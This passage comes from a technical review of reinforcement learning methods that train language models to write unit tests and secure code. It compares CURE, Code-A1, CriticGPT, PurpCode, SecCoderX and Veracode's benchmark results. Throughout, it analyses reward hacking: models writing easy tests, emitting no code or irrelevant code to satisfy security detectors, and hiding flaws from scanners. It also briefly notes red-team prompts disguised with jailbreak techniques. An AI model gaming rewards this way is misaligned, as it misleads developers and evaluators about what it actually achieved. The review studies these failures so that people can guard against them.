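If three of eight versions of `last_n` handle n = 0 correctly and five don't, a test that expects an empty list for n = 0 earns 5 points. Every version passes a test with n = 2, which earns 0, and a test that wrongly expects the whole list for n = 0 earns -5. The simpler reward would have given the first two tests the same score.

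The labels strongly affect which tests are rewarded. Suppose the existing tests never try zero, and one of the five faulty programs also has a typing error that makes it crash. The other seven programs then count as correct. The test for zero fails four of these seven and earns 0, while the trivial test with n equal to 2 fails only the crashing program and earns 1. Training would then favour the trivial test over the one that finds the bug. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, notes that CURE needs no correct programs but still depends on correct tests.

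Across five benchmarks, CURE raised the accuracy of two models' tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the share of tasks the models solved at the first attempt by 5.3 points. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points when the model used its own tests to choose among 16 programs. The tests improved much more than the programs did, perhaps because working out the answer for one input is often easier than writing a program that handles every input.

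When one model writes both the programs and the tests, and can read the program it is testing, it can increase its reward by writing easy tests that the program will pass. Hiding the program prevents this, but also prevents the model from aiming tests at that program's particular faults. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by training two separate models. One gets more reward when its programs pass the tests, and the other gets more when its tests are valid and the programs fail them.

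Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. When there are such tests, half of a program's reward comes from them, which discourages the program writer from reintroducing faults it had learned to avoid. In one example, a program for finding three numbers that add up to zero passed the human-written tests but returned duplicate answers. The trained test writer found the fault with the list -2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

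The average scores on three coding benchmarks improved only slightly on training with existing tests, labelled "human tests" here:

| Model size | Original | Human tests | One model, program hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Letting the test writer see the program seems to help. When the researchers hid the program from the 1.5-billion-parameter test writer, the program writer's score on HumanEval+ fell from 72.69% to 68.66%. The method may be useful mainly as a replacement for human-written tests rather than an improvement on them, though it still needs a correct solution to every training task.

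*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the test writer. Whenever it learns to expose a faulty program, the researchers sample other programs from GPT-4o-mini until they find one that passes the new test but fails the human-written ones. They considered asking for such a program directly, but worried that the test writer would learn to find artificial bugs. With Qwen2.5-7B, 36.99% of ATGen's tests had the right expected answer and exposed the fault, compared with 16.24% for UTGen, an earlier method based on supervised fine-tuning.

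*RM-RF* (2026) reports that UTRL trains a test writer to catch a program writer's bugs and trains the program writer to pass the tests.

### Keeping invalid tests out

A model rewarded whenever its tests make programs fail could write tests that expect wrong answers. Most methods prevent this by running a correct solution on the same input. ATGen rewards a test for exposing a fault only if the test's expected answer matches the correct solution's output. Code-A1 discards tests that repeat a call or crash the correct solution, and replaces wrong expected answers with correct ones to keep useful inputs.

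In Code-A1, the test writer must predict the answer, even though the training program could supply it. When the researchers removed that requirement, the share of the small model's tests with correct answers fell from 27.05% to 11.18%, and its programs scored slightly lower. Predicting the answer also discourages absurdly difficult inputs. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), which introduced UTGen, describes the same tension between making an input hard enough to expose a fault and keeping it simple enough for the model to predict the answer. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) separates the two aims, training the model first to write tests that agree with the correct solution and then to write tests that wrong programs fail.

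A supposedly correct solution can be faulty, as the HumanEval audit found. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reduces that risk by asking the model only for inputs. It keeps a set of inputs only if at least two verified human solutions give the same outputs.

*ACE* (2026) uses no expected answers. One model writes programs and then inputs meant to break them, and the method discards any input on which every program fails, because such inputs are usually invalid. Without an expected answer, a program can presumably fail only in obvious ways, such as crashing. The one-line `last_n` doesn't crash at zero, so ACE would miss the bug. And if every program crashed on a valid empty list because they all lacked the same check, the method would discard the input that revealed the mistake.

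If there are many tests, some of them can be wrong without doing much harm. Wang and colleagues show that, with enough tests, a correct program will pass more of them than a wrong one as long as:

$$
p\,(1-a) > (1-p)\,b
$$

Here p is the share of tests that are correct, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that it passes a wrong test. After a short CURE training run, a was 36.5% and b was 9.1%, so the condition holds even if only 13% of the tests are correct. The expected output in a wrong test is usually one that no program produces, so these tests seldom favour a wrong program.

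However, the proof assumes that mistakes in programs and tests are independent, which isn't true when both come from the same misreading. If the program and the test are both written to put the newest order first when that is wrong, the wrong program passes the wrong test. With b at 80%, more than half of the tests would have to be correct. Generating more tests from the same misreading wouldn't help.

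### Trained reviewers

A model that reviews code can also describe a fault in words, which is useful when there is no correct solution or test to compare the code with. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a reviewer trained at OpenAI. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 generation but is still a clear example of how to train a model to review code.

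To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model was trained to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Contractors ranked critiques more consistently when they knew about the inserted bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

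Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in over 80% on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The pieces of code were short and mostly shown without the surrounding project.

CriticGPT's main drawback was false alarms. It reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than human reviewers, though fewer than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing how strongly their search favoured longer critiques, but they didn't know which setting would be best for training. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people alone and made fewer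 false claims than the model alone.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

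McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would give a model better training data, but did not test this because training with and without the critic would have been too expensive. They point out that a critic with consistent biases could make the data worse. Mohsin and colleagues, by contrast, did use the judgement directly in training. Their test writer caught between 74% and 87% of wrong patches, depending on the collection, and rejected about one correct patch in five.

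Running code can also reduce a reviewer's false alarms. Microsoft Research's *BlueCodeAgent* is built on existing models, which tend to label safe code as vulnerable. When the agent flags a possible vulnerability, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a test around the code and runs it in an isolated environment to see whether the unsafe behaviour occurs. The agent also consults rules drawn from earlier attacks, which help it find faults it would otherwise miss.

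Together, the rules and tests raised F1, a score that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, by an average of 12.7%. That average covers three tasks, only one of which is finding vulnerable code, so it doesn't isolate the effect of running tests. A test may also fail to trigger a vulnerability because it used the wrong input, which could lead the agent to dismiss a correct warning.

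## Rewarding code that a vulnerability detector accepts

BlueCodeAgent runs hostile tests because ordinary ones seldom reveal a security flaw. They check that a program does what the user asked, and an insecure program usually does. Here is a function like MITRE's example of SQL injection, which searches a user's own items by name:

```python
def find_items(db, owner_id, name):
    return db.fetch_all(
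        "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = " + str(owner_id)
        + " AND name = '" + name + "'")
```

A search for "lamp" returns the user's lamps whether the code pastes the name into the command or uses a parameterised query. If the tests search only for ordinary items, both versions earn the same reward. GRPO then doesn't train the model to avoid injection, just as it didn't train the model to handle zero when the tests for `last_n` left out that case.

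*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) therefore pairs each functional test with a security test, which sends hostile input and checks for the harmful effect. Like the analysis tool in ProSec, a security test can accept a program that doesn't do the task, as *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out. For example, no attack on `find_items` would work if it always returned an empty list.

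### Detectors and their mistakes

The detector that needs the least computation is a static analysis tool with a fixed list of rules. It can reject every use of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, but it misses any weakness that its rules don't describe. Amazon's CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) collected 8,005 samples of Python code from before a known vulnerability was fixed, and CodeGuru confirmed a flaw of at least medium severity in 24.2% of them. Some samples may not show the fault without the rest of their project, so the tool's true miss rate is probably below 76% but unlikely to be small.

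A static tool can also give broken code a good score. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) tested three models on programming competition problems. StarCoder2-7B wrote valid Python only 20.2% of the time and passed all the tests 1.3% of the time, yet the tool reported no problems in 99.7% of its programs. DeepSeek-6.7B solved 14.3% of the problems and 96.3% of its programs were clean, so a ranking by security alone would put StarCoder2-7B, the weaker model, first.

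Developers can instead train a language model to recognise vulnerable code from labelled examples. The model can judge fragments that don't compile and isn't limited to written rules, but its mistakes are harder to predict. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that caught an average of 81% of the vulnerable programs in four collections. Only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable.

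A detector can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. Wu and colleagues illustrate what their detector learned with a C++ function that it correctly labels vulnerable. Its explanation is that the function writes to memory before checking an index, but the printed code checks the index first. That check tests only whether the index is too large, so the real fault may be that it allows a negative index. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded the detector only for its verdict, regardless of whether its explanation was correct.

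Attack tests run the program and try to exploit it. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed one rules out only that attack. Each task also needs its own test and a working environment, such as a database to inject commands into. Researchers have used attack tests more for evaluation than for training, and none of the three large systems below uses them as a reward.

### Adding correctness and security together

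The simplest way to reward both qualities is a weighted sum:

$$
R = a\,R_{\text{func}} + b\,R_{\text{sec}}
$$

R_func measures whether the program works and R_sec whether the detector accepts it. With both weights at 0.5, a working but vulnerable program scores the same as a useless one with no findings. The table compares the sum with two alternatives, each of which pays for security only if the code works:

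| Version of `find_items` | Weighted sum | R_func × R_sec | R_func × (0.5 + 0.5 R_sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, parameterised query | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works, open to injection | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always returns an empty list | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes, open to injection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference matters most on hard tasks. Suppose four of eight attempts crash and are open to injection, and the other four return an empty list. Under the weighted sum, the empty lists each get an advantage of 1, so the model learns to write safe code that doesn't solve the task. Both alternatives give every attempt zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Simple multiplication also gives zero to a working but vulnerable program, so a model that has not yet written a secure solution gets no credit for a correct one, but the reward in the last column keeps that credit.

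Sijwali and Saha used the sum with weights of 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security, which they measured with Bandit. Because their model rarely passed any tests, they gave partial credit. R_func is 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that just prints "hello" and has no Bandit findings therefore earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, more than the 0.6 earned by a program that passes every test but has the worst possible Bandit score.

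Their experiment is too small to show whether this helps or hurts. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and evaluated each version on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 of them, compared with 9 after supervised fine-tuning alone. One of its programs passed at least one test, while no other version's programs passed any.

Bandit found nothing in any version's programs, so the security term made no difference in the evaluation. This isn't surprising, since competition programs mostly read and print numbers. The average reward was 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the best, almost exactly the reward for a program that does nothing useful but has no Bandit findings. Partial credit for valid programs should have raised these averages further, so the evaluation apparently counted only passed tests. Sijwali and Saha call the study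 a pilot and list the missing comparisons, including one with the security term removed.

### PurpCode: learning rules, then practising them

Liu and colleagues trained their system, PurpCode, on a much larger scale. It also learns to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but most of its training prompts concern secure code.

Training PurpCode required requests that lead a model to write vulnerable programs. Ordinary requests rarely do, as Xu and colleagues found when building ProSec, so the PurpCode researchers did their own red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures). They gathered about 92,000 pieces of supposedly vulnerable code, kept the 7,288 in which an analysis tool confirmed a flaw, and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write requests that would lead to similar code. Some requests name a dangerous function. Others only describe a task where the flaw is likely, or give harmless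 starting code that is naturally continued in an unsafe way. This produced 69,000 prompts, some of which the researchers disguised further with known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

The quality of such prompts can affect the training. The ASTRA paper reports that test cases from its automated red-teaming system for coding assistants made alignment training 17% more effective.

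PurpCode's training has two stages. In rule learning, the researchers give the model security rules, including hints about the weakness that each prompt tends to cause, and have it answer each prompt eight times. For a request to load a YAML settings file, the hint recommends `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`, which can be unsafe on untrusted files. The researchers keep an answer that passes their checks and fine-tune the model to produce that answer and its reasoning without the prompt-specific hint.

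The second stage is GRPO on a mixture of about 143,000 prompts. Tests score the answers to ordinary programming tasks, CodeGuru scores the answers to security prompts, and a language model judges the answers to other questions. At first, an answer to a security prompt earned 1 if CodeGuru found nothing and 0 otherwise, so the model learned to earn the reward by writing no code. The researchers changed the rule so that secure code earns 1, a refusal earns 0.8 and vulnerable code earns 0.

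If seven attempts are vulnerable and one is a refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of 2.65. But if four attempts are secure and four are refusals, each refusal gets -1, because GRPO's scaling magnifies the small gap between the reward of 0.8 for refusing and 1 for secure code. So the model learns to refuse mainly where it can't yet write secure code. This part of the reward doesn't check whether the code does the task, so a clean but irrelevant program also earns 1. Only the ordinary programming tasks discourage the model from writing one.

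Liu and colleagues compared the stages on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, along with the same model trained by two earlier methods:

| Measure | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval: no CodeGuru finding | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec: no CodeQL finding | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval (Python): secure and working | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
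| Harmless security requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| HumanEval+ pass@1 | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

CodeGuru supplied the reward in training and also graded the CyberSecEval answers, so that gain could partly reflect learning what CodeGuru accepts. CodeLMSec uses a different tool, CodeQL, and PurpCode's score rose even more there, which counts against that explanation. But CodeLMSec doesn't check whether the program works, so a model can score nearly perfectly on it and still write broken code. SafeCoder scored 97.9% on it but produced secure, working code for only 20% of the CWEval tasks.

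CWEval tests whether the same program is both secure and correct, and PurpCode's score on it rose by four percentage points. All the CWEval scores in the table are multiples of four, which suggests that the benchmark has 25 tasks and that PurpCode solved one more. Reinforcement learning did not raise the score beyond what rule learning had achieved. PurpCode did not become more secure by refusing tasks or writing broken programs, as SafeCoder apparently did. Its score on MBPP+, another set of ordinary tasks, fell by about two points.

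In a competition run by Amazon, five university teams attacked an 8-billion-parameter PurpCode model. On 1,000 of the resulting conversations, CodeGuru accepted 77.6% of the answers from a larger version, PurpCode-32B, compared with 57.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had designed the attacks for PurpCode, which should have put it at a disadvantage, but CodeGuru was again both the training reward and the judge.

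### A trained detector as the reward

Wu and colleagues argue that static tools are too slow for reinforcement learning, cover too few weaknesses and often require code that compiles. Speed is the weakest objection, since Liu and colleagues used CodeGuru to check thousands of programs in under a minute by submitting them in batches. Limited coverage and the need for code that compiles are harder to avoid, especially in C and C++.

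For their own system, SecCoderX, Wu and colleagues started with collections of real vulnerable code. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested projects in which similar code might occur, then wrote a programming request for each. For example, C file-server code that mishandled links between files became a request for a Python function that creates a folder for automated build output. The final set has 24,000 requests in five languages and covers 24 CWE categories.

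The detector is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on explanations by GPT-4.1 and then trained with GRPO to give the right verdict. Its input names the weakness that the request was meant to provoke, which raised its F1 score from 64.0% to 67.9%.

The researchers had no tests for their 24,000 requests, so they used similarity to the model's original answer as a substitute for correctness. The reward is:

$$
r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})
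$$

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the right format.
- r_vul is 2 if the detector accepts the code and 0 otherwise.
- r_len is 1 if the code is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, -0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and -2 outside those limits.
- r_ast measures how much of the original's structure remains, from 0 to 1, ignoring names.

The last term is the bonus for security, and it turns into a penalty when the length is wrong. These are some possible results for correctly formatted answers:

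| New program compared with the original | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, slightly longer, similar structure | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Secure, same length, unrelated structure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Vulnerable and unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter, half the structure | 2 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Secure, almost empty | 2 | -2 | 0 | -3 |

This formula prevents a model from earning reward by writing nothing, but a clean program of the right length still earns 6 even if it does something else. The formula also assumes that security fixes make code longer, by adding conditions or `try`/`except` blocks. If the best repair replaces thirty lines of home-made parsing with one library call, the secure program earns less than the vulnerable original. A model can also add up to 50% more lines without losing reward, even if the extra checks do nothing, and Wu and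 colleagues did not measure unnecessary checks.

Their main result is the Effective Safety Rate (ESR). For N programs, it is:

$$
\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,s_i
$$

Here f_i is how well program i works, from 0 to 1, and s_i is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if it isn't. If half of a model's programs work but are vulnerable and the other half are secure but useless, it scores 50% on each quality separately and 0% on ESR. The following figures are averages over CyberSecEval and CWEval:

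| Model | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.96% | 17.15% | 11.60% | 21.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.44% | 19.49% | 13.08% | 31.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.45% | 20.15% | 20.53% | 35.82% |

The gain of about 10% that Wu and colleagues describe is relative, and amounts to 2 to 3.5 percentage points in absolute terms. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of secure programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functionality score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%.

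This evaluation didn't use the trained detector, so the gain can't come only from learning to satisfy it. But CyberSecEval has no functional tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how well the programs worked. On CWEval, which runs tests, ESR rose by only 1.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama.

Removing the detector's verdict from the reward lowered the average ESR by 2.6 points, so the verdict evidently helped train the model. Removing the structural comparison made programs slightly more secure but noticeably less functional. It also raised ESR, the researchers' own measure, by half a point, so by that measure the comparison wasn't needed.

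### Rewarding the tokens that make code secure

SecCoderX gives one score to a whole program, even though a single condition may be what makes it secure. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) directly reward the part of the code that makes it secure, much as Saqib and colleagues restricted preference training to the lines that differ between the paired programs.

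The SRCode system uses 2,500 tasks built from real vulnerable code and aimed mostly at C and C++. DeepSeek-R1 repaired the code, and CodeQL and human spot checks filtered the repairs. The model first learns to detect and repair vulnerabilities through supervised fine-tuning. PPO then trains it to write secure functions, with a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, as the teacher.

For every program, the teacher lists the tokens that implement a protection, such as a bounds check, and decides whether any vulnerability remains. Each token t_j in a program of L tokens then gets:

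$$
r(t_j) = r_{\text{orig}}(t_j) + \begin{cases}0.2 & \text{if the teacher listed } t_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_{\text{global}}/L & \text{if the program is vulnerable}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

A separate reward model supplies r_orig, and r_global is a penalty of at most 0.2 for the whole program. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty evenly because a vulnerability is often a missing check, which leaves no specific token to penalize.

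The reward for protective tokens can far outweigh the penalty for a vulnerability. Suppose a program of 200 tokens has ten protective tokens and one serious vulnerability. It earns 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 for the protections and loses 0.2 for the vulnerability. Setting r_orig aside, it scores 1.8, while a secure program that needed only five protective tokens scores 1.0. A parameterised query might need very few. The formula rewards each additional token that the teacher regards as protective, so it could encourage redundant checks, which the paper does not measure.

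It does report better results on programs that must both work and be secure. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, where CWEval requires both qualities and the other two benchmarks check only security:

| Training | CWEval (C/C++) | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
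| PPO with token rewards, no fine-tuning | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Full SRCode | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary PPO made the fine-tuned model slightly worse, and the improvement came from the token rewards. Scores on HumanEval Pro, a set of ordinary programming tasks, rose from 65.9% to 69.5%. The CWEval figures all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 52, so the full gain appears to be five tasks and the gain from the token rewards four. This is encouraging, but the gains are small enough that the experiment needs repeating.

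The teacher was not used for grading, but CodeQL was used both to filter the training data and to grade CodeLMSec. CWEval's functional tests are therefore the better evidence here too.

In one CWEval task, a C function has to read a list position from a string and return -1 if the position is invalid. The model trained with ordinary PPO checked the position correctly but then called `exit()`, which stops the whole program, so anyone who could send a bad value could shut the service down. The SRCode model, trained with the finer reward, made the same check but returned -1, as the task required.

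### Retests by other researchers

Several teams have rerun earlier secure-code methods with functional tests added and found large losses. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) tracked programs that worked before the security method changed them. Much of the apparent improvement came from deleting the vulnerable part of the program or producing irrelevant output. The static analysis tools also missed some real vulnerabilities.

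*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) retested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, which improves the prompt instead of the model. The study used 180 Python tasks and counted a program as a success only if CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the task's own tests all accepted it. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs that had counted as secure did not work, and static tools alone overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21. This criterion is strict, because one false alarm from GPT-4o can fail a good program. False alarms are less of a problem for the finding about programs that don't work.

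When the researchers also altered the prompts, the share of programs that were both secure and working fell to between 3% and 17%. Some changes were harmless, such as rephrasing a comment as a beginner's question. Others reversed the advice in a comment, such as changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", so a model that left out the validation was arguably following instructions.

The same weakness appears when a tool guides a model during generation, without any training. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that one such method, in one setting, raised the share of programs judged safe from 54.3% to 77.6%, while the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. On a benchmark of web applications, another method left two models with no working programs because it changed the address each server listens on. The study found much larger improvements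 when it measured security by the absence of warnings than when it ran tests, and concluded that optimising against static tools can hide vulnerabilities without fixing them.

These audits did not cover PurpCode, SecCoderX or SRCode, but rival researchers have retested PurpCode-14B and reported less favorable results than the original ones. Wu and colleagues found 76.5% of its CyberSecEval programs secure, almost exactly the published figure, but gave them a functionality score of only 46.4%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, with no security training, scored 66.7% for functionality and had a higher ESR, 40.2% against 32.3%. PurpCode started from a general model, not that coding model, so some of the gap may predate its training. In Quan and colleagues' test, PurpCode solved 52.0% of CWEval's Python tasks, as published, but only 25.0% of its C and C++ tasks. Its security training had not targeted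 those two languages.

ProSec performed very differently in two of these comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the CWEval score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 48% to 56%, the best result in their table. In Wu and colleagues' tests on smaller models, it lowered ESR every time. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they had to train the ProSec version themselves with data made for CodeLlama, although the method depends on finding a model's own mistakes. This mismatch might explain the drop for Qwen, but it can't explain the drop for CodeLlama. One team also tested only Python while the other tested five languages, so a method's effect on one model and language may be a poor predictor of its effect on another.

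## Security flaws that current models still write

Researchers tried most of these training methods on small open models. The larger models that many programmers now use also write vulnerable code, at rates that depend heavily on the task. Rates for single functions are a poor guide to rates for whole applications, where one flaw anywhere may be enough for an attacker, or for features in an existing project, where an agent has other people's code to read and copy.

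### Single functions: the Veracode series

Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, has tested models on the same 80 tasks since July 2025. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of weakness, with five tasks for each combination. The weaknesses are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography (relying on an algorithm that attackers can break) and log injection (copying a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets the user forge log entries).

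Each task gives the model one function with a comment in place of some of its code. In an example from Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), the function opens a database, and the comment describes a query for every column from the `users` table where the id matches the one provided. The model can paste the id into the SQL command or use a parameterised query. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode runs its own static analysis tool on the finished function, and a model's pass rate is the share of functions in which the tool doesn't find the weakness being tested.

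The average pass rate was 55% in July 2025. It was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published that July. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%. The company called the increase the first meaningful improvement since the series began.

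The two latest averages cover different sets of models, however. The 62% is the mean of the 18 models in the October ranking, while the 56% covers more than 100 models from four rounds of testing. Judging by Veracode's scores for July's 11 newest models, their average was between 55% and 59%, so the gain from one ranking to the next was three to seven percentage points.

Comparing models from the same developer a year apart is more informative:

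| Developer | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 70% | GPT-6 Sol: 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 50% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 72% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 55% | Grok 4.7: 69% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Coder 480B: 50% | Qwen 3.8-Max: 68% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 51% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62% |

Most of the year's progress came from other developers catching up with OpenAI. Veracode calls 73% a record, up from a previous high of 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% in October 2025. With 80 tasks, a difference of one percentage point is less than one task.

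The cause of the improvement is unclear. In October 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored better than other models. GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason first, scored only 52%. Veracode suggested that the reasoning acts as an internal code review, or that OpenAI had trained its models on security tasks. Both could be true, and the test can't separate their effects.

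Veracode has a commercial interest in the results. Its press release *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) recommends the company's own products, and in October Veracode argued that a mid-tier model with Veracode scanning is a better choice than a leading model with no verification. This interest matters more for the claim that 38% or 44% of AI-written code is vulnerable than for comparisons between models, which were all tested on the same tasks with the same scanner.

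Veracode's 44% failure rate doesn't apply to code in general, because Veracode chose tasks that each have a tempting insecure solution. While collecting data for ProSec, Xu and colleagues found that most programming requests don't have one. Veracode's infographic *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) nevertheless applies the rate to half of a company's codebase. The company's full report, however, warns readers not to treat the rate as the share of vulnerable code in real projects, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-код почти всегда работает, но безопасным оказывается лишь в 56% случаев* (2026).

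The test also doesn't check whether the code works. A model could pass by leaving out the database query, though Veracode inspected a small sample by hand and found this extremely rare. Such omissions could become more common if a developer trained a model to satisfy the scanner, as the retests of secure-code methods showed.

### Why some weaknesses persist

The pass rates for the four types have hardly changed, and they fall into two groups that are far apart:

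| Weakness | July 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | 13% |

Veracode attributes the difference to how much a model needs to know about the rest of the program. A parameterised query is safe whether or not the input is hostile, so a model can learn to use one every time. To prevent cross-site scripting or log injection, a programmer has to know which values came from a user, which may depend on functions in other files. In its spring update, Veracode concluded that current models cannot trace values in this way.

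The 80 tasks can't test that explanation because each contains only one function, so there is no data flow between functions to trace. Veracode itself points out that the models have no way of telling which values are unsafe. The low scores measure what a model does when it can't tell, which is usually to leave the text unchanged.

The standard protection against cross-site scripting is escaping, which replaces characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays as ordinary text. Leaving it out is sometimes the right decision. If the calling code has already escaped a customer's name and the function escapes it again, O'Reilly appears on the page as `O&#39;Reilly`. The right choice depends on whether the calling code has already escaped the name, which the task doesn't state. Escaping is still the safer guess, because a misspelled name does less harm than an attacker's script.

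Some newer models make that guess much more often. In August, Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed 50% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%. These models saw no more of the program than the models that averaged 15%, so they must have had a different default. By October, Veracode was calling cross-site scripting the easiest weakness to fix through pattern recognition, which contradicts its explanation from the spring.

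The October figure for cross-site scripting is hard to interpret. Veracode says the pass rate "rose to 18 percent" and that this was the main cause of the overall gain, and TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) repeated the number. But cross-site scripting makes up a quarter of the tasks, so a rise from 15% to 18% would raise the overall average by less than one point, and it actually rose by six. A rise of 18 points would account for most of the gain, so the release may contain an error.

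The numbers wouldn't match even with that correction. Each type has 20 tasks, so the four pass rates should average 62%, but they average 50.5%. The most likely reason is that the figures for each type include all the older models, while the headline figure covers only the latest 18.

If so, the 18% and 13% greatly understate what the leading models can do. If a model scores 73% overall, its pass rates on the four types add up to about 292 percentage points. Even if it never fails on SQL injection or cryptography, it must average about 46% on the other two.

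### Does the scanner cause the difference?

This function is open to log injection:

```python
def record_failure(log, username):
    log.write("Login failed: " + username + "\n")
```

An attacker can add a false entry to the log by typing a name that contains a line break followed by "Login succeeded: admin". A programmer can prevent this by rejecting names that contain line breaks or by replacing the line breaks with spaces.

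A scanner may recognise only the first repair. Veracode describes its tool as neither flow-sensitive nor path-sensitive, meaning that it doesn't track the order of statements or which branch of an `if` the program takes. Such a tool could report a flaw because the name reaches the log, even though the `if` has already blocked dangerous names. A parameterised query is easier to detect because it is a different way of calling the database. Scanner rules could therefore widen the gap between the types, although Veracode says it chose these four weaknesses partly because its tool detects them very accurately.

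Scanners can also make code look safer than it is. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of code from GitHub Copilot in which the CodeQL scanner found the expected weakness in 18.46% of samples and human inspectors found it in 73.84%.

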